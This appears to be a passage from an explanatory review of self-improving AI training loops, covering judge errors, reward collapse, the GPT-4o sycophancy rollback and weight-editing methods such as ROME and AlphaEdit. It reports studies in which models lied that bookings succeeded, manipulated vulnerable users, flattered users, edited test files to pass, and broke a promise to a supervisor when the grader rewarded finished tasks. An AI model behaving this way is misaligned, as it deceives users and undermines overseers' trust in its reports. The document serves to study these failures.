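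That result assumes the judge is equally likely to miss any failure, but a judge usually misses some kinds more than others. Suppose 20 per cent of attempts succeed, and the judge accepts 70 per cent of those. Another 2 per cent of attempts fail in a way the judge accepts 90 per cent of the time, and the judge rejects all other failures. It accepts only about 2 per cent of failures overall, so a system that learns to copy the accepted attempts jumps from 20 to 89 per cent success in one round. But if the judge stays the same, each round also multiplies the ratio of this kind of failure to success by 0.9/0.7. Success falls to 74 per cent after five rounds, 45 per cent after ten and 6 per cent after twenty.

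### Models that mark their own work

The same rise and fall appears when a model judges its own answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 32 answers to each mathematics problem and rewarded those that agreed with the most common one. This can work because the most common answer is right more often than a single answer. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate as before training. On two of the three training sets, it matched a model trained on the true answers.

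On the third set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, just as the reward rose sharply. The model had learned to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to every problem. Thirty-two identical answers always agree with the majority, so this earns the highest possible reward. Longer training on one of the other sets also ended in collapse.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that most of the models tested failed under prolonged training. A model specialised in mathematics stayed stable when the reward was based on majority votes, but even it collapsed after about 200 steps when the reward was its own confidence. Researchers still disagree about when such training works, according to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026).

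### 127 simulated lives

Most experiments on self-training cover only one or a few rounds. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) followed small models through 127 simulated lives of up to a year. In most of them, a 0.6-billion-parameter language model worked in WebShop, a simulated online shop, finding and buying products that matched customers' requests. It attempted 30 tasks a day, and a simulated customer reacted to each attempt. Every night, a judge chose the day's lessons, and the software trained a LoRA adapter on them and recent earlier lessons.

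An exam of 50 tasks that the model never trained on measured its progress on a scale from 0 to 100. Before training, it scored about 13. The first experiment compared judges over 14 days, with four or five lives for each:

| Judge | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63 |
| The customer's stated verdict, read without error | 42 |
| The model itself | 27 |
| The model itself, after hearing the customer | 23 |
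| No learning | 14 |

The models that judged themselves learned quickly at first. By day 7, those that worked alone averaged 55 and those that heard the customer averaged 45. In the second week, all of them got worse.

Kongsilp then ran five lives for a year with the self-judge that heard the customer. Their average score peaked at 52 around day 6 but was back to its starting level of 15 by day 14. After a year it was 5, and three of the five lives scored zero. One life trained on the true outcome reached 64 by day 14 and finished the year at 61. Three other adapter designs, meant to protect earlier learning, did not stop the self-judged models' decline.

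### A separate judge that reads the customer

Kongsilp's alternative was a second small model that received the customer's request and reaction, but not the work itself. Because this model was separate and its weights were frozen, training the working model could not change how success was judged. The first version was trained on one set of labelled reactions and used with a customer who reacted plainly. Four of the five lives that used it scored between 34 and 59 on day 14, after at most seven lessons each. Lives trained on the true outcome had about 250 lessons or more.

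Real people's reactions are less clear, so the next simulated customers also gave vague replies, moved on without a word, or gave up politely. Kongsilp built a second version of the judge using a larger model's labels for a wider range of reactions. Two of the five lives with this judge still did well, reaching 55 and 57. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. In each of those three, the judge had counted one to three polite give-ups as successes, and the system learned from them that night.

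In one case, a customer wanted men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60. The model bought nothing, and the customer left after writing "thank you so much for trying to help me!" The judge gave the attempt its top score, with 92 per cent confidence.

The simulation's rules help explain why the damage lasted. When the model bought nothing, half the customers gave up, compared with a tenth of those who got the wrong product. A model that learned to buy nothing therefore received more of the reactions that the judge tended to misread. It also had hardly any successes left to learn from. In the three collapsed lives, 96 to 100 per cent of all lessons were failures.

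The third version of the judge first asked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result at all. Thanks for trying, sarcasm and silence were not, and the model learned nothing from them. Kongsilp compared the two versions on 2,622 recorded reactions:

| Reaction read as a success | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|
| Plain acceptance | 70% | 59% |
| Give-ups and polite complaints | 15.8% | 1.0% |

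Four of the five lives with the third version scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 scored by lives trained on the true outcome. The fifth fell to zero after learning from a single give-up on its first night.

The four good lives also declined over the next six weeks. By day 60 they scored between 9 and 22, no better than with self-judging, although at most a tenth of their lessons were failures. They learned about two lessons a day, a tenth as many as with the true-outcome judge, because customers seldom gave a clear yes. The shortage of lessons may have caused the decline, but lives with the first judge kept their gains for two weeks on even fewer. Kongsilp suggests testing this by limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day.

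### How strong the evidence is

Across 97 WebShop lives, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons in the first 14 days tended to score lower on day 14 (rank correlation −0.81). Kongsilp points out that this correlation is partly circular, since a collapsed model produces only failures for the judge to accept. The correlation also comes mostly from differences between judges. Among the self-judged lives alone, the share of failures only weakly predicted which ones did well.

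The first night gives cleaner evidence, because all the lives started at about the same level. Of 20 lives with a separate frozen judge, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. Of the other thirteen, only one ended below 28, and it had never learned anything. These lives had at most six lessons that night, so one failed attempt could be most of the training.

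"Collapse" here means that a model almost stopped completing purchases. Before training, the model completed a purchase in 19 per cent of exam tasks, and the collapsed models did so in only 4 per cent. With the true outcome as judge, the model completed a purchase in 99 per cent of tasks by day 14, but the products it bought matched the requests no better than before. The models in these lives therefore mainly learned, or unlearned, to complete a purchase, and a subtler skill might be harder to gain or lose.

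The models had only 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, and larger ones may judge themselves better. All the customers were simulated. Unlike the others, the lives with the true outcome got no second attempts at failed tasks, so the judge may not account for the whole gap. Kongsilp built the third judge after seeing the second one fail, and its labelling guide included a give-up almost identical to the one about the loafers. The comparison on recorded reactions is therefore not an independent test.

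### When the user cannot see the result

Customers in WebShop knew what they had received. To test the judge on customers who didn't know the outcome, Kongsilp ran the models on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for airlines, shops and phone companies. Success there depends on the final state of a database that the customer never sees. A customer may ask an agent to cancel all their flights, be told that everything is fine, and sincerely thank the agent even though the bookings remain.

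The frozen judge read these customers correctly, yet 80 per cent of the attempts it accepted during the lives had failed. Before any training, it had accepted 6 per cent of completed airline tasks (s) and 30 per cent of failed ones (f). Because s is below f, the lessons contain a smaller share of successes than the model's ordinary work. If a quarter of airline tasks succeed, only about 6 per cent of the lessons are true successes.

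Over 30 days, the share of exam tasks completed by the 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on this judge fell from 23 to 4 per cent. On airline tasks, they averaged 2 per cent at the end, compared with 35 per cent for models trained on the true outcome. A judge that interpreted customers' reactions better would not have helped, because the customers did not have the missing information.

Even when the true outcome was used to judge success, the models' overall performance fell from 23 to 13 per cent. About three-quarters of their correct lessons came from airline tasks, where they succeeded most often. They improved on those tasks, but their success on phone problems, which they never practised, fell from 32 to 10 per cent. This only suggests that correct but unbalanced lessons can narrow a model's abilities, because there were just three runs for each judge, the tests were short and there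 were no untrained models for comparison.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

A judge of success can also be wrong when its judgments come from millions of real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

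In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the episode to focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. Its second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was more specific. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

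Changes that are harmless individually can cause harm together. In a hypothetical example, a candid answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.4 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.8 and 0.9. If the total is a weighted average of the two, the flattering answer scores higher once the ratings carry more than about 29 per cent of the weight. Raising their weight from zero to 15 per cent would leave the candid answer ahead, but raising it again to 30 per cent would put the flattering answer ahead.

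OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response. The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because the test relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on both the test and the reward.

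OpenAI called this an early assessment, and neither account reports an experiment that removed only the ratings, so it is uncertain how much they contributed. The episode also involved just one update, which OpenAI withdrew within days, so it shows how a biased judge can affect a model but not how a loop can become unstable over many rounds. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, went further than the company and called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

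Developers of a chatbot for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger came close to Lowe's view. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of the chatbot and judges models that predict users' ratings unsuitable as a direct training reward. People often gave no rating to a useful clarifying question and saved their thumbs-up for the final answer, so the ratings favoured long answers over questions. People also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries and flattery are common. The developers kept the ratings as one of several scores for ranking possible training examples.

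### Targeting the users who can be gamed

Rewarding a model for users' approval gives it an incentive to influence them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how far this influence can go. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The users wanted emotional support, help with a booking, advice about a risky choice, or answers to political questions.

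Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the booking task, the tool always failed, but the user could not see this and tended to give a bad rating if the model admitted it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In the emotional-support task, it learned to encourage destructive habits in users who wanted encouragement.

Williams and colleagues then made only 2 per cent of the support users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The model learned to recognise these users from background details and treated everyone else properly. Suppose a manipulative reply raises the chance of a thumbs-up by 50 percentage points among the 2 per cent and lowers it by 50 points among the rest. Using it on everybody would lower the overall thumbs-up rate by 48 points, but using it only on the 2 per cent raises the rate by 1 point, so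 a developer watching that rate sees a slight improvement.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change, and when 2 per cent of users were gameable, they showed no difference from the original model. Adding ordinary safety examples improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the training data.

Using a second language model to filter out harmful conversations before training worked somewhat better. In the booking task, this stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter removed the obvious failures but left the ones it could not recognise, as in the example of the judge that misses one kind of failure.

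The main weakness of this evidence is its reliance on simulated users, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the simulated reactions were unrealistic. Their argument needs only a small minority of real users to react as the simulated ones did. They found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but did not test the largest models. Users can also exploit the feedback process on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that one person's prompts and ratings can lead a model to make false claims to other users.

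### Learning to please the grader

A model might learn a particular way to fool its judge, or it might learn the more general strategy of working out what the judge rewards and doing that. As long as the judge rewards what the developer wants, a model with this strategy behaves just like one that shares the developer's aims, and every action it learns from may be a real success.

To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about their grader. They trained two copies of each model on thousands of invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that preferred one style of code and users who preferred another. For the other copy, the preferences were swapped. If each copy then writes code in the style its own grader prefers, the model is following the grader. The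 documents included the users' preference because a model might otherwise assume that users wanted the same thing as the grader.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four stages of a single reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, taken before any safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the model sided more with the grader at later stages, whether the conflict was with the user, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Its choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

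They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The documents set a grader who valued finished tasks against leaders who valued honesty, or the reverse:

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader valued finished tasks | Broke the promise when the grader valued honesty |
|---|---|---|
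| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

So the late model was more honest than the early one when it believed that honesty would be rewarded, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. A developer who tested it only under a grader that rewarded honesty would have seen an improvement.

Training on a faulty judge strengthened the tendency. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models that learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. In the code-style test, the effect of the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned a broader habit.

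One explanation is that pleasing the grader works in every training task, whereas most other habits work only in some. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes this habit more likely to emerge. The o3 evidence comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the invented documents may have changed the models in other ways. The evidence also does not show how the released o3 behaved after safety training. But it gives developers a reason to check how a model behaves when nothing suggests it will be graded.

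### What a better judge can do

Freezing a separate judge stops the working model from lowering the standard, but the model can still learn to exploit the judge's errors. *CharacterFlywheel* describes a deployed chatbot trained to score well on reward models that predicted which responses people would find more engaging. The reward model based on user conversations rated version 12 above its predecessor 70.7 per cent of the time, the best result so far. Yet in an A/B test, engagement depth was 2.9 per cent lower with version 12 than with the previous version.

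A second reward model, based on the company's internal conversations, had scored version 12 higher only 43.7 per cent of the time. The developers now treat such disagreement as a warning and aim to keep a new version's win rate below 65 per cent. The next three versions stayed within that limit, and engagement rose again. This supports comparing two reward models, though the limit is based on a single failure. Engagement is also an imperfect measure of success, because people may spend longer with a chatbot that is bad for them.

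A frozen judge also goes out of date. One of the reward models in *CharacterFlywheel* picked the preferred response 61 per cent of the time in live chats from its own training period, but only 50 to 51 per cent of the time in three later batches, which is no better than chance. Adding new human judgements to its training restored its accuracy. A judge may do badly on unfamiliar work too. Kongsilp set the second judge to accept at most 3 per cent of negative reactions, but a copy trained without booking and ordering conversations accepted 8.1 per cent of the negative reactions in those conversations.

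Abstaining from unclear cases raises precision if it removes a larger share of the failures than of the successes. *RESTRAIN* (2025) applies the idea to models that learn from their own majority votes. It reduces collapse by giving less weight to problems on which the model's answers differ and penalising answers given with low confidence. But a model can be confidently and consistently wrong. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reviews several such safeguards, including one triggered when correct answers start to disappear from the vote, and notes that the reward still depends on the model's own answers. Abstaining also leaves fewer successes to learn from, and Kongsilp's third judge let the models learn from only 10 to 13 per cent of their good attempts.

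Verified outcomes provide information that neither the model nor a polite user can supply. A program can check whether a flight is still in the database, and a shop can see whether a customer later returns a pair of shoes. Kongsilp proposes learning from customers' actions, because a customer may end a conversation politely without buying anything. But the evidence may arrive weeks later, and people return shoes for many reasons.

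Software tests are the most common form of verification, and they have gaps. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models on test suites that wrongly accepted some programs. The share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow during training, which is what the theory predicts when s is well above f. But close to half of the reward for wrongly accepted programs went to programs with real bugs, concentrated in tasks that developers could have identified beforehand. An acceptable average error rate can therefore hide a group of tasks in which the model is regularly rewarded for faulty work.

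A developer who cannot verify every outcome can still verify a sample. Checking 50 randomly chosen lessons estimates the precision with a standard error of at most 7 percentage points, enough to distinguish 94 per cent from 53. Shafayat and colleagues used a small set of problems with known answers to stop training near peak performance. The first few updates deserve the most checking, and they may also take the least work to check. None of Kongsilp's lives with a frozen judge had more than six lessons on its first night, so a person could have read them all before the model trained on them.

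## Writing new knowledge into a model's weights

A lesson the judge got right is useful only if the system can apply it later. The developer can store the lesson in a note or train it into the model's weights, which researchers call knowledge injection. The training has to add the lesson without damaging what the model has already learned. For example, the coding assistant might need to learn that the team has replaced one library with another.

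The most familiar method is to fine-tune the model on many restatements of the lesson. A language model writes these in different forms, such as a migration guide, a code review, and a set of questions with answers. Variety matters because a model trained on a single sentence may learn only to produce that sentence.

In direct editing, software instead picks a layer that supplies the old answer and calculates a small change to its weights so that it supplies the new one.

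Distillation works like the self-distillation in CLaaS, but uses a note instead of feedback. The developer trains the model to answer without the note the way it answers with it. If the note raises the share of programs that use the new library from 10 to 95 per cent, training moves the model's share without the note from 10 towards 95. The model answers a request for a birthday poem much the same way with or without the note, so training on such requests barely changes its answers to them. Distillation cannot teach the model to apply the lesson better than it does when given the note, and it also teaches the model any mistakes it makes in applying the note.

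### A rank-one edit

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced the best-known editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing). The researchers first corrupted the subject of a sentence in the input to GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, then restored the network's internal states one at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer. The states that mattered most were in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name.

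ROME treats part of such a layer as a table that maps keys to values. The key k is a list of numbers that represents the subject, and the value v is a list that represents what the model recalls about it. The layer's weights W turn one into the other by multiplication, so the old value is Wk. To store a new value v, ROME changes the weights to

W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The matrix C is the sum of kkᵀ over the keys in a sample of Wikipedia text, so it records which directions the model's usual keys point in. Multiplying the new weights by k gives Wk + (v − Wk) = v, the intended value. Of all the changes to W that give this result, the formula's change alters the values of the sampled keys least, measured by total squared error.

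Suppose each key is two numbers and each value is one number, where −1 means Seattle and 1 means Paris. The weights are W = (−1, −1/3). The Space Needle and Pike Place Market are both in Seattle and have similar keys, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). Multiplying either key by W gives −1. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, an editor has to raise its value by 2, from −1 to 1.

If C is the identity matrix, the formula adds 2 × (1, 0) and W becomes (1, −1/3). The Space Needle now gives 1, but the market gives 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so it has moved most of the way to Paris too. Suppose instead that the sample contains the market's key nine times, and the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) once each. The formula then adds about 2 × (1, −1.02):

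| Key | Before the edit | After, with C as the identity | After, with C from the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle (1, 0) | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pike Place Market (0.8, 0.6) | −1 | 0.6 | −0.62 |
| An unrelated subject (0, 1) | −0.33 | −0.33 | −2.37 |

The market dominates the sample, so it stays closer to Seattle. The total squared disturbance over the sample, excluding the edited key, falls from 23.0 to 5.4. But the formula does this by shifting much of the disturbance to the unrelated subject, which the first edit did not disturb.

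Real keys have thousands of numbers, which leaves far more room to avoid such collisions. In a test of 7,500 false facts on GPT-2 XL, ROME made the new answer more likely than the old one almost every time, and for 96.4 per cent of rephrased prompts. For related subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the right answer was more likely than the false one in 75.4 per cent of cases, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing.

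### What happens after many edits

A deployed system would need to make many edits to the same model, and their side effects add up. Two random directions in a space of d dimensions overlap by about 1/√d. If the keys were random and C were the identity, n edits would disturb an unrelated value by about √(n/d) times the size of one deliberate change. GPT-2 XL's keys have 6,400 dimensions, so the disturbance would be about 12 per cent after 100 edits and 40 per cent after 1,000. It would be larger for related subjects, because their keys overlap more.

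Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, made such sequences of edits to GPT-2 XL and to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Nearly every ROME edit succeeded at first, but the model slowly forgot earlier edits and got worse at ordinary tasks such as judging the sentiment of a film review. Then, somewhere between the 100th and the 1,000th edit, a single edit caused the model to forget almost all the earlier ones and fail at the ordinary tasks, and new edits soon stopped working.

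Gupta and colleagues found that one of the fatal edits did the same damage when they applied it to a fresh model. Such an edit moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as a normal one. Slow drift was therefore not the cause, even though the failure looks like bursting in an adaptive controller.

The sudden collapse was largely avoidable. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) corrected an inconsistency in how the original software used keys, and the corrected version kept its performance on ordinary tasks over long sequences of edits. The slow decline is harder to remove, and performance still falls gradually with the corrected version, according to the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025). In Gupta and colleagues' tests, MEMIT, a related method that spreads each edit over several layers, forgot about a third as many facts as ROME. No single edit made it collapse, but it too broke down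 after about 1,400 edits.

### Editing only where nothing is stored

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, proposed to protect existing facts exactly instead of trading them off against the new one. They collect the keys of facts to preserve in a matrix K₀ and calculate a projection P that removes from any proposed change Δ the part that would act on those keys. Then

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

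so the preserved facts keep their values however large the edit is. The directions that P leaves available are the null space of K₀.

In the Space Needle example, protecting the market's key leaves only changes proportional to (0.6, −0.8). Adding (2, −2.67) gives the Space Needle its new value of 1 and leaves the market at exactly −1. The unrelated subject, which is unprotected, moves from −0.33 to −3. If the editor protected that subject as well, no direction of change would remain and the edit would be impossible.

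Fang and colleagues estimate K₀ from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia. Keys from that many facts vary at least slightly in almost every direction, so the method treats directions with very little variation as free. After 2,000 edits to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the new answer was more likely than the old one for 98.9 per cent of the edited facts, against 65.7 per cent for MEMIT. Accuracy on neighbouring facts still fell from 89.5 to 67.9 per cent, so the mathematical guarantee does not cover everything a user would want to preserve.

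Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit**"*, confirmed these success rates and then kept editing. Because the test compares two answers, a model with no preference between them would score about 50 per cent:

| Model | After 2,000 edits | After 5,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
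| GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

GPT-J's recovery is odd because further edits would not normally repair a model that earlier edits ruined. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether it is real or an artefact of the test. The decline of the larger Llama model is better established. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 over 10,000 edits, and it refused unsafe requests less reliably. *HiEdit* (2026) also reports a significant drop at 8,000 edits for AlphaEdit on this model. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) found that the main directions of the edited weights rotated steadily over 10,000 edits as the model's general abilities collapsed.

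AlphaEdit's results also depend on the model's design and on the sample of protected facts. In Suresh and Hariharan's tests it worked well on Qwen2.5 but failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2. On the newer Qwen3, *Moir* (2026) found that mathematics and coding scores fell almost to zero when the protected keys were drawn from ordinary Wikipedia text, but the scores stayed near their original level with a different sample. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) explains that a null space estimated from a finite sample is approximate, so each edit slightly changes the knowledge it should preserve, and these changes accumulate.

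The number of edits a model can tolerate depends on the method, and newer methods allow more. HiEdit kept strong scores through 20,000 edits, and *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) reports that its method, StableEdit, remained robust through 2 million. However, a model that scores well on an editing benchmark may still be unable to use what it stored.

### Using a fact or only repeating it

Many editing benchmarks make success too easy. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Mirage of Model Editing* that the usual test supplies the correct earlier words as the model produces its answer and cuts the answer off at the correct length, which an ordinary user can't do. When edited models answered without this help, six methods had an average success rate of 38.5 per cent on Llama 2, compared with about 96 per cent in earlier studies. ROME scored 58.5 per cent, slightly below a form of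 plain fine-tuning at 61.1 per cent. After 1,000 successive edits, the average was about 10 per cent. The six methods did not include AlphaEdit.

A model that answers a question correctly after an edit may also get the same fact wrong when the prompt is worded differently. Gupta and colleagues edited facts into GPT-2 XL as answers to questions, then tested the model on the same facts by giving it sentences to complete. It gave the wrong answer in about 70 per cent of cases. For example, it had learned to answer that the musician Herb Pomeroy attended Harvard, but it completed "Herb Pomeroy attended the college of" with Oxford University.

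In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether models reason with an injected fact. They gave Llama 3.3 70B false facts, for example that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then gave it related tasks that didn't mention the fact, such as writing code for a smart oven, drafting safety rules for a bakery kitchen, or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

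The edited models mostly failed to apply the fact in such tasks. Models fine-tuned on 40,000 synthetic documents about it, mixed with as many ordinary web pages, usually did, and the variety of the documents was an important reason. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit because Slocum and colleagues had to break each detailed story into single-sentence edits, although lessons from experience are often detailed stories too.

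Putting the fact in the model's instructions worked about as well as fine-tuning in these related tasks. But when another model argued against the fact over four turns, the instructed model often gave it up, while the fine-tuned model usually defended it. Fine-tuning failed mainly with facts that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a changed law of gravity. The fine-tuned model's persistence can be a disadvantage in a system that learns from its own actions, because it would be just as hard to argue the model out of a false lesson that a faulty judge had accepted.

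### A model that writes its own training material

In the fine-tuning experiments, people chose how to restate each fact. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model to make that choice itself. Their system, SEAL, has an inner loop that changes the weights and an outer loop that improves the training material:

1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications, which Zweiger and colleagues call a self-edit.
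2. The software trains a LoRA adapter on that list.
3. The adapted model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. After repeating this for five self-edits per passage, the software keeps the one that led to the best answers, and trains the original model to write more like it.

They ran two rounds of 50 passages on Qwen2.5, with 7 billion parameters, and then tested it on new passages. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly when the model learned one passage at a time or 200 together:

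| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the untrained model's implications | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone achieved almost nothing, which supports the case for restatements. Training on SEAL's material worked slightly better than training on material from GPT-4.1, a much larger model. Asking the untrained model to rewrite the passage in several ways, instead of listing its implications, worked better than either and scored 49.4 per cent without the outer loop. Adding the outer loop raised the score to 55.6 per cent. The wording of the request therefore mattered at least as much as the reinforcement learning.

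The outer loop takes a lot of computation because every reward requires training and testing a separate adapted model. One round took 750 such trials and about six hours on two high-end processors. The loop also needs questions with known answers for each passage, which most lessons from live use lack. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions, but that would bring back the problem of a system grading its own work.

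They also applied eight self-edits in a row and retested the model on the earlier passages after each one. Its performance on those passages declined gradually but did not collapse. They had not tried to prevent forgetting. A follow-up, *STABLE* (2025), checks each self-edit for signs of forgetting before accepting it.

### Why some training forgets less

Catastrophic forgetting also depends on where the training examples come from. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) taught a small Qwen model mathematics, chemistry and tool use, either by supervised fine-tuning on supplied answers or by reinforcement learning on its own attempts. At the same level of success on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved much more of the model's existing ability on unrelated tasks. A robot-control model showed the same difference.

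The best predictor of forgetting was how far training had moved the model's output probabilities on the new task. They measured this with the KL divergence,

KL = Σ π₀(y) log(π₀(y)/π(y))

where π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities of answer y before and after training. Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and both A and B are correct. Reinforcement learning takes probability from C and shares it between A and B in roughly their existing proportions, giving about 0.85, 0.14 and 0.01. If the supplied answers happen always to be B, supervised training might instead give 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. Both models are right 99 per cent of the time, but the divergence is 0.78 for the first and 3.25 for the second.

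Shenfeld and colleagues reproduced this situation in a small network trained to classify handwritten digits as even or odd, where any digit of the same parity counted as a correct answer. KL divergence explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34 to 58 per cent for measures of how far the weights had moved. When they used supervised training on the correct answers closest to the network's existing probabilities, the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore helps because it trains on the model's own outputs, and other methods that stay close to those outputs should help too.

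The relationship was weaker in language models, where divergence explained 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but reported a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and forgetting, which means divergence explained about 27 per cent of the variation. Because a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting, a developer can use it as a warning but not as a substitute for testing old abilities.

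The number of weights changed does not explain the difference Shenfeld and colleagues observed. Reinforcement learning appeared to change fewer weights, but they traced this to the number format used in training. That format, bfloat16, stores numbers just above 1 in steps of 1/128, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 leaves it unchanged. With a more precise format, the updates were no longer sparse, but the models performed identically. This result does not rule out methods that deliberately restrict an update to a few weights.

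Self-distillation fits the divergence explanation well because it trains the model towards its own behaviour with a little more information. That may be why the models trained on WildChat conversations kept their other abilities, and why self-distillation tolerated old records in the CLaaS test. Self-distillation also has an advantage over reinforcement learning for teaching new facts. Reinforcement learning hardly strengthens an answer that the model almost never gives, as with Cursor Tab's rarely shown suggestions, whereas a note in the context makes that answer likely immediately.

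### Leaving the weights fixed

Storing lessons as text avoids forgetting in the weights. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested this approach with an agent that handled bank customers' requests. The agent could search about 700 policy documents but had to work out which rules applied. After each of 97 tasks, it wrote a short rule about what to do or avoid in that situation, which it could search for later. It attempted every task four times, and the underlying model, Mistral Large, did not change.

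When the agent was told only whether it had succeeded or failed, it succeeded 1.6 times as often as one that could search the documents but kept no rules. When it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure, it succeeded 2.6 times as often. It solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the agent without memory never solved. With corrections, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, improved from 24.8 to 39.7 per cent. Each model also improved when it read the rules the other had written, whereas one model generally cannot use weights learned by another.

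The gains came from repeating the same tasks. In the first round, the learning agents did no better than the agent without memory. The test is therefore good evidence that notes help with recurring requests, but weak evidence for new ones. The feedback was also free of errors, unlike the customers' reactions in the previous section. Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system.

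Text can interfere with old abilities too. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) had an agent write itself a short instruction after repairing faulty programs. When the agent used the instruction for every type of fault, its average score was 0.713, compared with 0.775 for an agent that learned nothing. When the software supplied the same instruction only for the type of fault it came from, the score rose to 0.816. In 27 further runs with the types in random order, using instructions for every type scored only 0.008 lower than learning nothing, so the size of the harm depends on which lesson comes first. The remedy was to show the instruction less often, whereas removing a lesson's side effects from a set of weights usually requires more training or going back to an older version.

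The case for changing the weights is strongest when the lesson is a skill. In the CLaaS test, training prepared the model for new groups of attacks far better than feedback kept in the context. SEAL gave a similar result on visual puzzles, where a small Llama model had to infer a rule from a few examples. The model solved none with the examples in its context, but succeeded in 72.5 per cent of attempts after choosing its own training settings and updating its weights. However, Zweiger and colleagues used only eight test puzzles, which they had selected because this kind of training could solve them. The result shows that weight updates can produce an ability that examples in the context do not, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

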